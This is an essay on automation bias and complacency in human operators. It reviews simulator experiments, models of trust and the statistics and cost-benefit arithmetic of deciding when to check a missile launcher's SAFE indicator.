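None of these experiments shows why the contrary evidence failed to prevent the mistake. The pilots might never have looked at the other instruments, looked without registering the readings, or registered them and decided the warning was more believable. Manzey and colleagues designed their two experiments partly to separate these possibilities.

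The participants, all engineering students, supervised a simulated life-support system for a remote space capsule. When something broke, such as a valve or a sensor, they had to identify the fault and order the right repair. They also had to record the carbon dioxide level every minute and click an icon whenever it appeared. An automated aid proposed a diagnosis for each fault. The readings needed to check the diagnosis stayed hidden until the participant clicked on them, and then appeared for ten seconds, so the computer recorded every reading each person opened.

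The first experiment had 56 participants, 42 of whom had some version of the aid. They had passed a test on the system, and the experimenters had told them to check each diagnosis before ordering a repair. The aid gave 18 correct diagnoses in a row and then a wrong one, which 18 of the 42 accepted. Only one of the 14 without an aid misdiagnosed the same fault.

Seven of those 18 had not opened all the readings they needed. The other 11 had opened them all and still ordered the wrong repair, even though the readings clearly contradicted the aid. Participants who caught the error spent more time on each reading at this point than they had before, while those who accepted the wrong diagnosis kept to their usual pace. The researchers suspected that many of those who accepted it had looked at the readings without taking in what they saw.

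To test this, they ran a second experiment with 88 participants. As soon as a participant had accepted or rejected the aid's wrong diagnosis, the simulation stopped and the experimenters asked which readings the person had opened and what those readings had shown. This time 11 people accepted the wrong diagnosis. Six hadn't opened everything they needed. Four had opened everything but couldn't correctly report what they had seen. Three of them said that a nitrogen flow was normal, as it would have been if the aid had been right, when it had been much too low. Only one person knew that the readings contradicted the aid and accepted its diagnosis anyway, and he couldn't give a clear reason.

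The distinction matters for a SAFE light because each kind of mistake leaves different evidence.

| What goes wrong | Example at the launcher's console | What an investigator would find | People in the second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not looking | The operator never opens the camera picture | No record of her opening it | 6 |
| Looking without taking in | She opens the picture but doesn't register that the barrier is out of place | A record of her opening it, but a wrong or missing memory of what it showed | 4 |
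| Explaining away | She sees the barrier out of place and decides that the camera is faulty | An accurate memory of the picture and a reason for dismissing it | 1 |

Eleven people are too few to establish how common each mistake is. Few participants explained readings away, partly because the readings were unambiguous and the participants knew them well. The drain-pipe temperatures that William Zewe explained away at Three Mile Island were much more ambiguous. If a launcher's camera had a dirty lens and the barrier was half in shadow, an operator could probably explain away the image more easily than participants could explain away the readings in the simulated capsule.

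Some evidence suggests that professionals also look at a display without taking in what it shows. Manzey and colleagues cite a simulator study by Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens (2007) that tracked pilots' eyes. Some pilots looked at the indicator for the flight computer's mode and still made errors about the mode. A rule requiring the operator to look at the camera before sending a crew forward would therefore deal with only part of the problem, as would a log that records only that she opened the picture.

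### Which checks people drop

The click records also show that participants in the first experiment stopped opening useful but non-essential readings over the three blocks in which the aid worked. They kept opening about 94 percent of the essential ones. The researchers consider this sensible, since the skipped readings were not needed to confirm a diagnosis.

Participants skipped more of the check when it was difficult. They completed nearly 98 percent of it when two readings were enough to confirm a diagnosis, but 91 percent for the most complex faults. Confirming those faults required intervening in the system and watching what happened, and most participants with the most highly automated aid tended to skip the interventions and only open the readings.

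Glancing at a camera picture is like opening a reading, while asking a colleague to drive to the launcher and open the housing is more like an intervention. If the pattern carries over, operators will keep glancing at the picture, which takes little effort, long after they have stopped requesting the more laborious inspection. On many launchers, only that inspection would show where the barrier is.

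The second experiment, however, gave no evidence that a longer good record makes people more likely to accept a wrong diagnosis. Some participants had seen five correct diagnoses before the wrong one, and others had seen 20. Among those who had never known the aid to fail, six of 22 accepted the wrong diagnosis after five correct ones, and three of 22 did so after 20. The difference isn't statistically significant.

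Seeing the aid fail made a clearer difference. Nine of the 44 participants who had never seen it fail accepted the wrong diagnosis, compared with two of the 44 who had seen it fail at the start. In one comparison, the early failure sharply lowered participants' trust, which took about 20 correct diagnoses to return to its starting level, but their checking stayed nearly complete throughout. Seeing a SAFE light fail once might therefore keep an operator checking even after she trusts it again, though the experiment lasted only hours.

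### A wrong light and a dark one

A display can fail by giving a wrong report or by giving none. *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation* (Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, 2015) compared these two failures in another simulated process-control task. An automated aid gave participants correct advice for several trials. Then, without warning, it gave one group wrong advice and another group no advice.

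Both groups did worse than they had with the working aid. Those who got no advice took longer and were somewhat less accurate, as you would expect of people who had come to depend on help. Wrong advice reduced accuracy much more. The people who lost the aid at least knew they had to find the fault themselves.

The missile crews at F.E. Warren were in roughly the same position as the group with no advice, and the launcher's operator would be too if her SAFE light went dark. If the light stayed green while the barrier was open, that would be like getting wrong advice.

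### Which results hold up

In experiments with different tasks, people with an automated aid have repeatedly accepted wrong reports that the evidence in front of them contradicted, even after explicit warnings that the aid could fail. In a second experiment, Skitka used the same flight simulator with 144 students, some working alone and some in pairs, and varied how strongly the training stressed checking. Averaged over all conditions, the students obeyed 3.25 of six wrong instructions and missed 1.85 of six unannounced events.

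The rates at which people accept a wrong diagnosis vary too much to apply any one of them to a weapon. Manzey and colleagues summarise two earlier studies with a task like the space capsule one, in which 21 percent and 75 percent of participants accepted a wrong diagnosis. In their own two experiments, the rates were 43 percent and 12.5 percent, and half the participants in the second had already seen the aid fail. The rate evidently depends on the people, their experience and the difficulty of the check.

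The evidence is also mixed on whether people defer more to an aid that recommends an action than to one that only describes the situation. In the icing experiment, wrong reports did more harm when the aid also recommended what to do. Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) also found that accuracy in a simulated military command task suffered most when the aid wrongly recommended a specific best decision. But in the first capsule experiment, an aid that only diagnosed the fault misled 43 percent of its users, and one that would also carry out the repair misled 36 percent. The difference was not significant. It is therefore unclear whether a console that reads CLEAR TO APPROACH would mislead a crew more often than one that reads SAFE.

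Operators at a launcher may check a display less often than participants did in the laboratory, or more often. The participants could check a report with a few clicks, and the evidence they needed was always there. Checking is much harder for an operator whose barrier sits in a closed housing, and people dropped harder checks more often. But nobody in a simulator could be killed, and an operator who is about to send colleagues in front of a weapon may take more care than a student would. The experiments don't settle which difference has the larger effect. They also compressed into a few hours a process that takes months or years at work, and Manzey and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell how this affected the size of their results.

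### Does "complacency" explain anything?

Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel argued in *Human factors and folk models* (2004) that attributing such errors to complacency relabels them without explaining them. Suppose a crew walks in front of a live launcher because the light was green, and an investigator concludes that the operator was complacent. His only evidence is that she didn't check the barrier, but that is also what he set out to explain, so no discovery about her could prove him wrong. Dekker and Hollnagel wanted researchers to replace such broad terms with specific, measurable processes.

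Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens replied in *Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Trust in Automation* (2008) that researchers can measure states such as trust through people's behaviour, physiology and answers to questions, separately from whether the person succeeds at the task. If the measurements are separate, a claim that such a state affects success can turn out to be false, so the claim is not circular.

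The capsule experiments are a good test of this reply because the researchers worked out in advance which readings each diagnosis required. A participant who opened fewer was checking too little, whether or not an error followed. In the second experiment, almost everyone who had never seen the aid fail skipped some checks, but only a minority accepted the wrong diagnosis. Checking too little is therefore distinct from making the error, as Parasuraman and his co-authors claimed.

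The same data give Dekker and Hollnagel some support. In the first experiment, people who accepted the wrong diagnosis did not differ from those who caught it in how many essential readings they opened, or in how long they spent on each while the aid was still working. The two groups diverged only when the wrong diagnosis appeared. An investigator who called all 18 misled participants complacent, in the sense of checking too little, would have been wrong about 11 of them.

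The reply seems right about the laboratory, where researchers can record each look and compare it with a standard. Accident investigators seldom have such a record or standard. To call the launcher's operator complacent in the sense used here, they would need to know how often she looked at the camera and how often she should have looked, given the failure rate and the stakes. The second is hard to determine. Without that information, "she did not look at the camera for 40 minutes while steering another vehicle" is a more useful finding than "she was complacent", because it identifies something her employer could change. Calling Zewe complacent would be misleading as well as vague, because he knew about the contrary evidence and had reasons for dismissing it.

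## How can operators judge a display whose errors they rarely see?

To decide how often to look at the camera, the launcher's operator needs some idea of how often her SAFE light is wrong. People usually learn this by using a machine, noticing when it fails, and adjusting their trust. Researchers have studied this process for decades, but mostly with machines whose faults soon became visible, whereas a false safe indication may never be noticed.

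### Trust after a fault

Much of the evidence comes from a simulated dairy, which Jieun Lee (2020) rebuilt in *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control*. A pump moves raw milk from a vat through a heater to a valve. In her version, milk between 70 and 85°C flows on to the output vat, cooler milk returns to the first vat, and hotter milk burns and goes to waste. Participants try to produce as much pasteurised milk as they can, and can run the pump by hand or leave it on automatic.

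*Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (John Lee, 1992) reports four experiments with a plant of this kind. In the first, some faults were brief and others continued, and both affected trust over several trials. According to Lee and See's summary, trust fell after a brief fault and then recovered. When a fault continued, trust fell until participants understood the fault and learned to work around it. Jieun Lee adds that trust did not fully return to its earlier level.

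Lee and Moray described these changes with an equation that goes back only one trial. *Building the LEM2\*R3 Model of Pilot Trust and Dynamic Workload Allocation* (Raeth and Reising, 1998) reports that including earlier trials did not improve the fit. In such an equation, the effect of a fault fades exponentially. As a hypothetical example, if a fault lowers trust by 10 points and 80 percent of the shortfall carries over to each new trial, the shortfall is about 3 points after five good trials and about 1 point after ten.

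In this model, trust recovers because the next trials go well, whether or not anyone has repaired the fault. Operators can sensibly judge a milk pump this way, since a pump that is still faulty will soon spoil more milk. But if a SAFE light once stayed green while a barrier was open, twenty uneventful green lights afterwards give operators almost no evidence about whether it would do so again.

Raeth and Reising adapted the equation for combat pilots by adding a measure of danger and a longer memory. They based both additions on their reading of the literature, because the original experiments had taken place in "benign" settings. Their account of how trust recovers in people who are themselves in danger was therefore an assumption.

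*Trust in automation. Part II. Experimental studies of trust and human intervention* (Muir and Moray, 1996) reports two further experiments with a simulated plant. Participants based their trust mainly on how competent the automation seemed. Any sign of incompetence significantly lowered their trust, even if it had no effect on the plant's overall performance. Lee and See add that a small but unpredictable fault damaged trust more than a large, constant one.

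This sensitivity would help the launcher's operator if the light flickered or changed for no reason, but not if it stayed green while a barrier was open, because she would see no sign of incompetence. Muir and Moray also found that participants monitored automation less the more they trusted it, which would make her less likely to find the error by other means.

They also found that distrust of one function of a component spread to another of its functions, but not to an independent component. That is reasonable as long as people know which components are independent. Suppose the launcher's fuel gauge freezes. The operator may keep trusting her SAFE light because it looks like a separate instrument, even though the same computer drives both. She would then overlook the possibility that a single fault has affected both.

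Reliance depends on self-confidence as well as trust. Lee and See describe a study in which a car navigation aid's errors reduced drivers' trust and reliance more in a familiar city than in an unfamiliar one. The launcher's operator is always like a driver in an unfamiliar city, because she has no independent knowledge of the barrier to check the light against.

The details of how trust grows are less settled. Muir and Moray found that participants' early trust was most closely related to faith, their expectation that the machine would cope with situations they hadn't yet seen. When Jieun Lee repeated the experiment with 12 male students, the best predictor was dependability, or how much people felt they could count on the machine as a whole. She also concluded that faults had relatively small effects on trust. The samples were small and the studies were decades apart, so it would be unwise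 to base a rule for weapon crews on any particular order in which trust develops or time it takes to recover.

### Grounds for trust besides a good record

Lee and See divide the information that supports trust into performance, process and purpose. Performance is what the machine does and has done, such as a light that matched the barrier's position whenever somebody checked. Process is how the machine works. For example, current might reach the light only when the barrier is in the blocking position. Purpose is what the designers built it for. They may have intended the light to show crews when they could approach, or only to show maintainers that the motor had run.

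An operator who has seen the light perform well may conclude that its mechanism is sound. But as long as the hardware worked, the light would have the same good record whether it was connected to her button, the motor shaft or the barrier. She can find out which one it is connected to from a wiring diagram, but not from her own experience of green lights.

A description of what automation is for can also lead operators to trust it before they have any record of its performance. Participants who received a written account of the automation's purpose from Muir and Moray started with high trust based on that purpose. A launcher manual that told crews "SAFE means the launcher is safe to approach" might have the same effect without mentioning what the sensor measures.

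Besides calibration and resolution, Lee and See consider how specific a person's trust is. Functional specificity means trusting different parts of a system to different degrees. For example, an operator might trust the lamp for the radio link but doubt the one for the barrier because she knows the barrier's sensor is old. Temporal specificity means changing one's trust as the system's capability changes from moment to moment, so an operator would trust the light less on a morning when ice might have jammed the linkage.

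Lee and See recommend training people in how the situation affects automation, and they cite a study in which such training improved air traffic controllers' trust in decision aids. The launcher's operator would need this knowledge because she can't learn from errors that no one discovers. It is also hard to tell whether she trusts the light too much or too little, because without error reports even her employer may not know how reliable it is.

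### What 300 successful checks are worth

Suppose that somebody goes out to the launcher after each of 300 SAFE commands, opens the housing, and finds that the barrier matches the light every time. If the two disagree at some fixed rate *p*, and one command has no effect on the next, the chance of 300 agreements in a row is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. That chance drops to 5 percent when *p* is about 1 percent. So 1 percent is the 95 percent upper bound on the rate of disagreement. (A useful shortcut is to divide three by the number of checks.)

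This bound covers all disagreements between the light and the barrier. But before anyone walks in front of the launcher, the crew specifically needs to know whether the light would reveal a barrier that had failed to close. If the barrier fails once in 1,000 commands, there is a 74 percent chance that 300 checks will include no failures.

Suppose somebody wired the lamp straight to a battery, so that it glows green regardless of the barrier. This useless lamp has a 74 percent chance of passing all 300 checks, while a perfect one is certain to pass. If an inspector began with a 10 percent suspicion that the lamp was useless, passing the checks should reduce that suspicion only to about 7.6 percent. Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018) distinguish between a system that is reliable because it does not break down and one that is reliable because its output is correct. The battery lamp hardly ever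 breaks down, so it is very reliable in the first sense.

An operator's ordinary experience is much weaker evidence than 300 inspections, because nobody opens the housing. She knows only that she saw a green light and that no accident followed. Suppose that one unsafe launcher in 1,000 goes off or otherwise shows its condition. She would then have a 99.97 percent chance of getting through 300 uses without incident with the battery lamp, compared with 100 percent with a perfect lamp. After those 300 uses she may well feel that the light is reliable, but her experience would have been almost exactly the same with a lamp connected to nothing.

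The errors that people discover could mislead an operator further. Only false unsafe indications prompt tests, as on the *Niels Juel*, so after some years she may have heard of several of them and no false safe ones. She may then conclude that the light's errors are usually false unsafe indications, although false safe ones could have gone unnoticed.

If the barrier works 999 times in 1,000, even the battery lamp will be right 99.9 percent of the time, but only because the barrier is reliable. If mud or ice makes the barrier fail once in 20 commands, the lamp will be wrong once in 20 commands. The crew bought the light for those conditions, and its record in good weather doesn't show how accurate it will be in them.

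### Creating the fault on purpose

A fault test deliberately creates the unsafe cases that rarely occur in normal use. With the explosives removed, a technician holds the barrier open, sends the SAFE command and watches the light. One test is enough to expose the battery lamp, which 300 inspections of a working launcher would probably miss.

A light that catches some faults and misses others needs more tests. If it correctly reports all 10 of 10 unsafe cases, the 95 percent upper bound on the share it misses is still 26 percent. Lowering the bound to 5 percent takes 59 tests without a miss, and lowering it to 1 percent takes 299. If the barrier fails by itself once in 1,000 commands, a crew that waited for those failures would have to inspect the launcher after each of about 59,000 commands to collect 59 of them.

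These bounds assume that the test faults are a fair sample of the faults that occur in service, and technicians can easily break that assumption. If a technician tests the lamp that depends on a sensor on the motor shaft by disconnecting the motor, the shaft doesn't turn, the lamp stays dark, and it passes. Repeating this test 59 times would not show how the lamp responds to a snapped linkage, when the shaft turns but the barrier doesn't move. The technician also has to disconnect the linkage, freeze the reading, and interrupt the radio link. Even then, the tests cover only the faults that somebody thought of.

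Lee and See mention that participants running a simulated dairy sometimes knowingly let the plant perform worse to learn how the automation behaved. They risked only simulated losses. The launcher's operator can't experiment like this with a live weapon, so somebody else has to arrange the tests and tell her the results.

### Green lights and red lights

Joachim Meyer (2001) distinguished two ways of depending on a warning system. Compliance means acting when the system signals a hazard, as when a crew stays back because the red ARMED light is on. Reliance, in Meyer's narrower sense, means taking no precautions while the system indicates that all is well, as when a crew walks up to the launcher without inspecting it first because the light is green.

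False alarms should affect compliance much more than reliance. Suppose crews send 100,000 SAFE commands and the hardware fails once in 1,000, leaving 100 launchers unsafe. Each launcher then shows either green or red.

| Unsafe launchers wrongly shown green | Safe launchers wrongly shown red | Red lights that are right | Green lights that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1% | 50% | 1 in 100,000 |
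| 1% | 1% | 9% | 1 in 99,000 |
| 10% | 1% | 8% | 1 in 9,900 |

Between the top two rows, false unsafe indications become ten times as common. The share of red lights that are right falls from half to about one in eleven, while green lights are almost as reliable as before. In the bottom row, the display misses ten times as many unsafe launchers. The reliability of red lights barely changes, but a green light is ten times as likely to be wrong.

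A crew with the display in the middle row will see about ten false red lights for every true one. They might understandably begin to treat red as a nuisance, and then the one true warning might not keep them back. Lee and See report that people tend to respond more slowly to warnings after false alarms. In one experiment, a rumour that understated the false alarm rate counteracted this delay. That shows how much people's responses depend on what they have heard about a system, and a rumour could just as easily be wrong in the dangerous direction.

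It is harder to predict whether false red lights also make people doubt green ones. Arithmetically, false reds give little or no reason to doubt a green. But Muir and Moray's participants carried distrust from one function of a component to another, and an operator may well think of a lamp that turns red or green as one component. If she does, false alarms would lead her to check green lights more often, which would take time but might occasionally catch an open barrier.

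Meyer found that people were more cautious with systems that signalled hazards than with systems that signalled normal operation. Some jobs depend almost entirely on the absence of a signal. In *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency*, Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares (2025) describe one type of shore-based operator who oversees autonomous ships and stays on standby until a ship's system signals that it needs help. If the system fails to detect that it needs help, the operator receives no signal, just as when the ship is operating normally. The operator of a launcher console that stayed dark except for a red danger light would be in the same position.

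### Does experience or temperament help?

Choosing suspicious people as operators may not solve the problem. In 1993, Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman used a questionnaire to measure people's tendency to trust automation. Lee and See report that when the automation's reliability stayed constant, people who scored high on the scale detected 53.4 percent of its failures, while those who scored low detected only 18.7 percent. One possible explanation, which Lee and See say needs more research, is that trusting people are better at adjusting their trust to what a system can do.

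Professional experience doesn't reliably make people more sceptical either. In a study by Victor Riley, pilots trusted and relied on automation more than students did, apparently because they were more used to it. The pilots' trust may have been justified, since most cockpit automation works well. But operators can't learn how a particular SAFE light gets its reading just from their experience of good automation in general.

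*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), by Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, reports a preregistered experiment on how experience with AI affects people's response to its advice. The 9,000 adults, from nine countries, did an identification task in a national security scenario, with advice from a human or AI aid. Those with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject the algorithm's advice. Automation bias appeared among people with a little more knowledge and levelled off among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they know.

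If the same pattern held for weapon crews, a short introduction to a new console could make operators more willing to accept its reports without making them better at spotting wrong ones. The experiment doesn't establish this, because it trained no one and only compared people who already differed in knowledge. The participants were also members of the public, and an AI adviser that identifies objects gives its user more to think about than a lamp does.

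The remote ship operators in Zhang and colleagues' review are more like the launcher's operator, since they too supervise distant hardware through a screen. The review covers 100 studies and gathers ways of measuring trust, including questionnaires, records of what operators do, and brain measurements. These could show how much an operator trusts her SAFE light and how her trust changes during a shift. To find out whether she trusts it too much, researchers would also need to know how often the light shows SAFE when the launcher is unsafe, which someone would have to measure by testing the light with the barrier open.

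## When is it reasonable to accept the report without checking?

Even if an operator knew exactly how often her SAFE light was wrong, she would still have to decide whether to check a particular green light. Checking takes time. Suppose a colleague needs half an hour to drive to the launcher, open the housing and look at the barrier. If the operator sends 20 SAFE commands a day, he would need ten hours to check them all, and a crew would be waiting each time.

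The check can also hurt people, since the colleague may be walking up to a live weapon. He may knock the barrier out of place or leave a connector loose, causing the fault he was checking for. The alarm on the *Niels Juel* arose during a mandatory test of the missiles. Watching the camera is safer for him, but it takes the operator's attention off the vehicle she is steering, and the vehicle could run someone over.

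A reliable display spares people from having to check for themselves. Drivers trust the fuel gauge without measuring the fuel, and we don't call them careless, even though gauges sometimes fail. An operator who checked every time the display showed "safe" would get almost no benefit from it. So if the display is wrong and a crew is harmed, the operator may still have made a good decision and been unlucky.

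### How often should she have looked?

Neville Moray, who had worked on the experiments with simulated plants, developed this defence with Toshiyuki Inagaki in a 2000 paper. They argued that researchers can show an operator is complacent only by comparing how often she checks with the optimal rate. A missed failure doesn't prove complacency, because an operator who checks at the optimal rate will still miss some failures.

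Suppose the launcher's barrier sometimes slips out of place for ten seconds and springs back. The operator has other duties, so the best she can do is look at the camera once a minute. She will miss about five slips in six. An investigator who counted only the misses would call her complacent, even though any change in her routine would have made the whole job less safe. *Complacency*, an article by the aviation consultancy Aerossurance, quotes Moray and Inagaki's warning that "so-called complacent behaviour may rather be the fault of poor systems design".

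One might find the optimal rate with a simple model. Suppose that a slipped barrier now stays out of place until the operator notices, and that slips happen *f* times an hour on average. Let *c* be the loss from each look and *h* the loss from each hour of an unnoticed slip. If she looks every *T* hours, a slip goes unnoticed for *T*/2 hours on average, so the average total loss per hour is *c*/*T* + *fhT*/2, which is lowest when *T* = √(2*c*/(*fh*)).

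If each check costs $1 of an operator's time, an unnoticed slip costs $500 an hour in added danger, and slips happen once in 1,000 hours, she should check every two hours. If better hardware reduces slips to one in 100,000 hours, she should check every 20 hours. Making the launcher a hundred times more reliable justifies only a tenfold cut in checks. An operator who responded by never checking again would be complacent even by Moray and Inagaki's standard.

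Bagheri and Jamieson (2004), in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, calculated such a standard for a flight simulation with several tasks, one of them automated, and applied it to data from earlier research. People working with constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently, which resembles the familiar laboratory finding that steady automation makes people worse at catching failures. But their monitoring became more efficient over time. Bagheri and Jamieson considered this inconsistent with complacency, which one would expect to grow as the automation kept working.

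In their model, the optimal strategy was the same however reliable the automation was, but in the camera example it depends on the failure rate, so the best strategy evidently varies with the job. Moray and Inagaki's requirement also applies to anyone who defends the launcher's operator, because nobody can show that she checked often enough without knowing the optimal rate of checking.

### What one check is worth

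After a SAFE command, the operator can have someone check the launcher or send the crew forward without a check. If the hardware fails to reach a safe state once in 1,000 commands, 1,000 out of a million commands leave the launcher unsafe.

A lamp that merely echoes the command glows green every time. Its green light tells her nothing about the barrier, and the risk stays at 1 in 1,000. Now suppose that the lamp senses the barrier instead, and misses 5 percent of unsafe cases. It glows green for only 50 of the 1,000 unsafe launchers. If it is also right about nearly all the 999,000 safe ones, Bayes' theorem gives the chance that a launcher with a green light is unsafe:

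(0.001 × 0.05) / (0.001 × 0.05 + 0.999 × 1) ≈ 0.00005, or about 1 in 20,000.

Let *p* be the chance that a launcher reported safe is actually unsafe. Let *C* be the cost of a perfect check, which always finds an unsafe launcher and never causes harm, and let *L* be the average loss when a crew approaches an unsafe launcher. The average loss from skipping the check is *pL*, so checking is worthwhile when *pL* is greater than *C*, or equivalently when *L* is more than 1/*p* times *C*.

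| Lamp | Unsafe launchers shown green, per million commands | Chance that a green launcher is unsafe | Checking pays when the loss exceeds its cost by more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Echoes the command | 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 times |
| Senses the barrier, misses 5% of unsafe cases | 50 | about 1 in 20,000 | about 20,000 times |

If each check takes half an hour, the colleague would spend an average of 500 hours to find one unsafe launcher that the echoing lamp had shown as safe. With the sensing lamp, he would spend about 10,000 hours, or roughly five years of full-time work.

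The loss *L* is easy to overstate, because many crews who approached an unsafe launcher would come back unharmed. Suppose a check costs $100 and the employer counts a death as a loss of $10 million. If every approach to an unsafe launcher killed someone, the loss would be 100,000 times the cost of the check, and checking would be worthwhile with either lamp. If one approach in ten killed someone, the ratio would be 10,000, and checking would be worthwhile only with the echoing lamp. If one in 1,000 did, the ratio would be 100, and checking wouldn't be worthwhile with either lamp.

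Real checks are imperfect. If the camera reveals only four out of five open barriers, the 20,000 in the table becomes 25,000. Checking in person also puts the colleague at risk. If he goes ahead of a crew of four, one person faces the danger instead of four, but if he is the whole crew, he may just face it earlier.

A check that introduces errors can increase the risk when the display is already reliable. Suppose the colleague disturbs the barrier and leaves the launcher unsafe once in 10,000 visits. With the echoing lamp, his visit still reduces the risk from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000. With the sensing lamp, it raises the risk from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 10,000.

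### Numbers that nobody has

The calculation is sound, but it depends on figures that an operator seldom knows. On a day when mud or ice makes the barrier fail once in 20 commands, the same sensing lamp leaves a risk of about 1 in 380. If the only evidence for the lamp is that it caught all ten faults in ten tests, it could plausibly miss as many as 26 percent of unsafe cases, which would make the risk about 1 in 3,800 in good weather and 1 in 74 on the icy day. The operator sees the same green light in every case, but the loss needed to justify a check falls from 20,000 times the burden of checking to 74 times.

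People who don't know the odds may guess them from recent experience. Aerossurance describes a 2015 near miss close to Bessacarr, Doncaster. Railway track workers had walked back from their site without incident while trains were running, and after lunch they assumed they could do so again. One safe walk was almost no evidence about the danger. For the same reason, the absence of an accident after a green light is almost no evidence about the barrier.

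Gemma Innes-Jones, a consultant whose 2012 paper the article discusses, wanted investigators to replace "complacency" by asking whether the person perceived the risk and, if so, whether they tolerated it. In the launcher calculation, an operator who fails to perceive the risk underestimates *p*. One who tolerates it may estimate *p* correctly but give less weight to the loss, or more to the delay, than the crew would. Better information would help the operator who missed the risk but might not change the decision of one who tolerated it.

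The calculation also leaves out what a check can reveal about later commands. If a technician has connected the lamp to the wrong part, one inspection that finds the mistake protects every later crew. Some checks may therefore be worthwhile even when checking every launcher is not. This supports testing the lamp with the barrier deliberately held open more than it supports routine visits.

### When one loss is too many

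An organisation can reasonably weigh the average loss against the effort of checking if it can absorb an occasional loss, as an insurer can with dented cars. But the half-hours that other crews save by skipping checks don't help a crew killed in front of a launcher, and a single nuclear weapon failure could do more harm than any saving would justify.

Expected losses can still guide the decision if the loss is given its full weight. The harm from an accidental nuclear explosion is far more than 20,000 times the burden of an ordinary inspection, so inspecting is worthwhile unless the inspection is itself dangerous. A check that misses 5 percent of unsafe cases reduces a risk of 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 400,000, provided it shares no fault with the light. Another such check reduces it to 1 in 8 million. Each extra check is justified only if the possible loss is 20 times as large as the previous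 check required, and checking should stop when the danger of handling the weapon outweighs the remaining risk.

Very low risk estimates deserve suspicion. If an engineer calculates a risk of one in a billion, the chance that he has left out something important is probably much greater than that. For example, the official assurances before the Goldsboro crash covered what people might do but not an aircraft breaking up.

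### Who pays for the check and who pays for the mistake

The calculation so far includes everyone's costs and losses, but the operator may experience only some of them. If she asks for an inspection, her supervisor sees the delay and may complain. Skipping it saves her time but leaves the crew at risk. Suppose she bears the full cost of the check but gives harm to the crew only a tenth of its proper weight. With the sensing lamp, she will ask for a check only if the loss is more than 200,000 times the cost, even though 20,000 times would justify the check when everyone's interests are counted fully.

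*When the Monitoring AI Is Usually Right, Your Team Stops Watching*, a trade-press commentary in RTInsights, describes a similar division in companies, where the operations department handles alerts and a separate risk department bears the losses. When the monitoring system misses a real problem, operations gets no alert and the risk department has no record to review. A commentary can't show how common this is, but the same division exists whenever the person at the console is kilometres from the people in front of the weapon.

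An operator can also be biased toward checking. If she expects blame for an accident but not for a delay, she may demand inspections that put her colleagues in more danger than relying on the status light would. Either way, she may be acting sensibly given what she personally stands to lose, but the employer can't assume her choice is best for the crew.

### Do people respond to these costs?

If operators skip checks partly because checking takes too much effort, making it easier should lead them to check more. Experiments that vary how hard it is to check give this idea some support.

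In *Age-Related Differences in Reliance Behavior Attributable to Costs*, Ezer, Fisk and Rogers (2008) gave 32 people, half aged 18 to 28 and half 65 to 74, a counting task and an imperfect decision aid. They varied the penalties for making an error and for verifying the aid's answer, and recorded how often people agreed with the aid without counting for themselves. People relied on it less when the penalty for an error was higher, as the launcher calculation implies they should. The older group adjusted less to changes in the penalties, and participants generally tended to rely on the aid too little.

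The paper's abstract states that people relied on the aid *more* when verification cost less, which is puzzling because a lower cost should encourage checking. This may be a wording error. Until that is clear, the study is better evidence about the cost of errors than about the cost of checks. Ezer and colleagues advise designers to consider stating the costs of reliance explicitly, because people interpret them differently. For the launcher, that would mean telling the operator how long an inspection takes and how many people will stand in front of the weapon.

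*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) provides clearer evidence. In five experiments, a total of 731 people had to work out which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80 percent of the time. Some participants also saw an explanation, which was the AI's route marked on the maze. When the AI was wrong, this route went through a wall, so anyone who traced it could catch the error. The researchers measured overreliance as the share of wrong suggestions that people accepted.

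The marked route made no clear difference on mazes of 10 by 10 and 25 by 25 squares. On 50 by 50 mazes, which are hard to solve alone, people who saw the route accepted fewer wrong suggestions. Other participants got the route as a long list of directions, such as "left, up, right", which they had to trace themselves. They accepted wrong suggestions about as often as people who got no explanation. In another version, the part of the route beyond the wall turned blue, and nobody accepted a wrong suggestion, though only 15 people saw that version.

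People also accepted fewer wrong suggestions when a correct answer earned a larger bonus. In that experiment, 114 people solved the hardest mazes for a bonus of 1 cent per correct answer in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other. In another experiment, 76 people could give up part of their pay for an explanation, and they gave up more when the maze was harder or the explanation was easier to read. Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that overreliance is at least partly a strategic choice. They suggest that explanations failed to reduce it in some earlier studies because checking the explanation took about as much effort as doing the task.

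For the launcher, these results support making the check easier rather than urging the operator to be careful. With the sensing lamp, an inspection that costs $100 is worthwhile only if the average loss exceeds $2 million. If a clear picture of the barrier, shown beside the SAFE light, lets her check with 10 cents' worth of attention, the check is worthwhile once the average loss exceeds $2,000. A page of voltages and shaft angles would probably have the same problem as the written directions, which contained the evidence but took too much effort to use.

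After the practice rounds, participants in the maze studies, like her, did not find out which suggestions had been wrong. But they had practised with an AI that failed one time in five, so they knew that errors were common. Someone whose light is wrong once in 20,000 times has much less reason to look, even at a picture that takes a second to read. The participants were also online workers solving puzzles for small sums, and the researchers doubt that the results would hold unchanged when a mistake could do serious harm.

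People also seem to choose more sensibly when they know how good the automation is and how good they are without it. Liang, Sloane and colleagues (2022) gave participants both kinds of information in three experiments with an algorithm that advised them. Participants ignored the algorithm on easier tasks and relied on it on harder ones. When they had more opportunities to learn about the algorithm, they relied on it more, but they also experimented with it and verified its recommendations more. People can therefore rely more on automation without checking it less, at least when they can compare its performance with their own, though the launcher's operator usually has no figure for either.

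### When acceptance is justified

An employer could justify a rule of accepting a green light without checking if technicians had tested the light with unsafe hardware, under the kinds of fault and weather it would meet in service. The employer would also have to show that the remaining risk to the crew, counted in full, was smaller than the delay and danger of checking. The people who choose the equipment should do this work because they can see both the delays and the losses, while an operator in the middle of a mission has no time for it. Once they have done it properly, the operator acts reasonably by following the rule.

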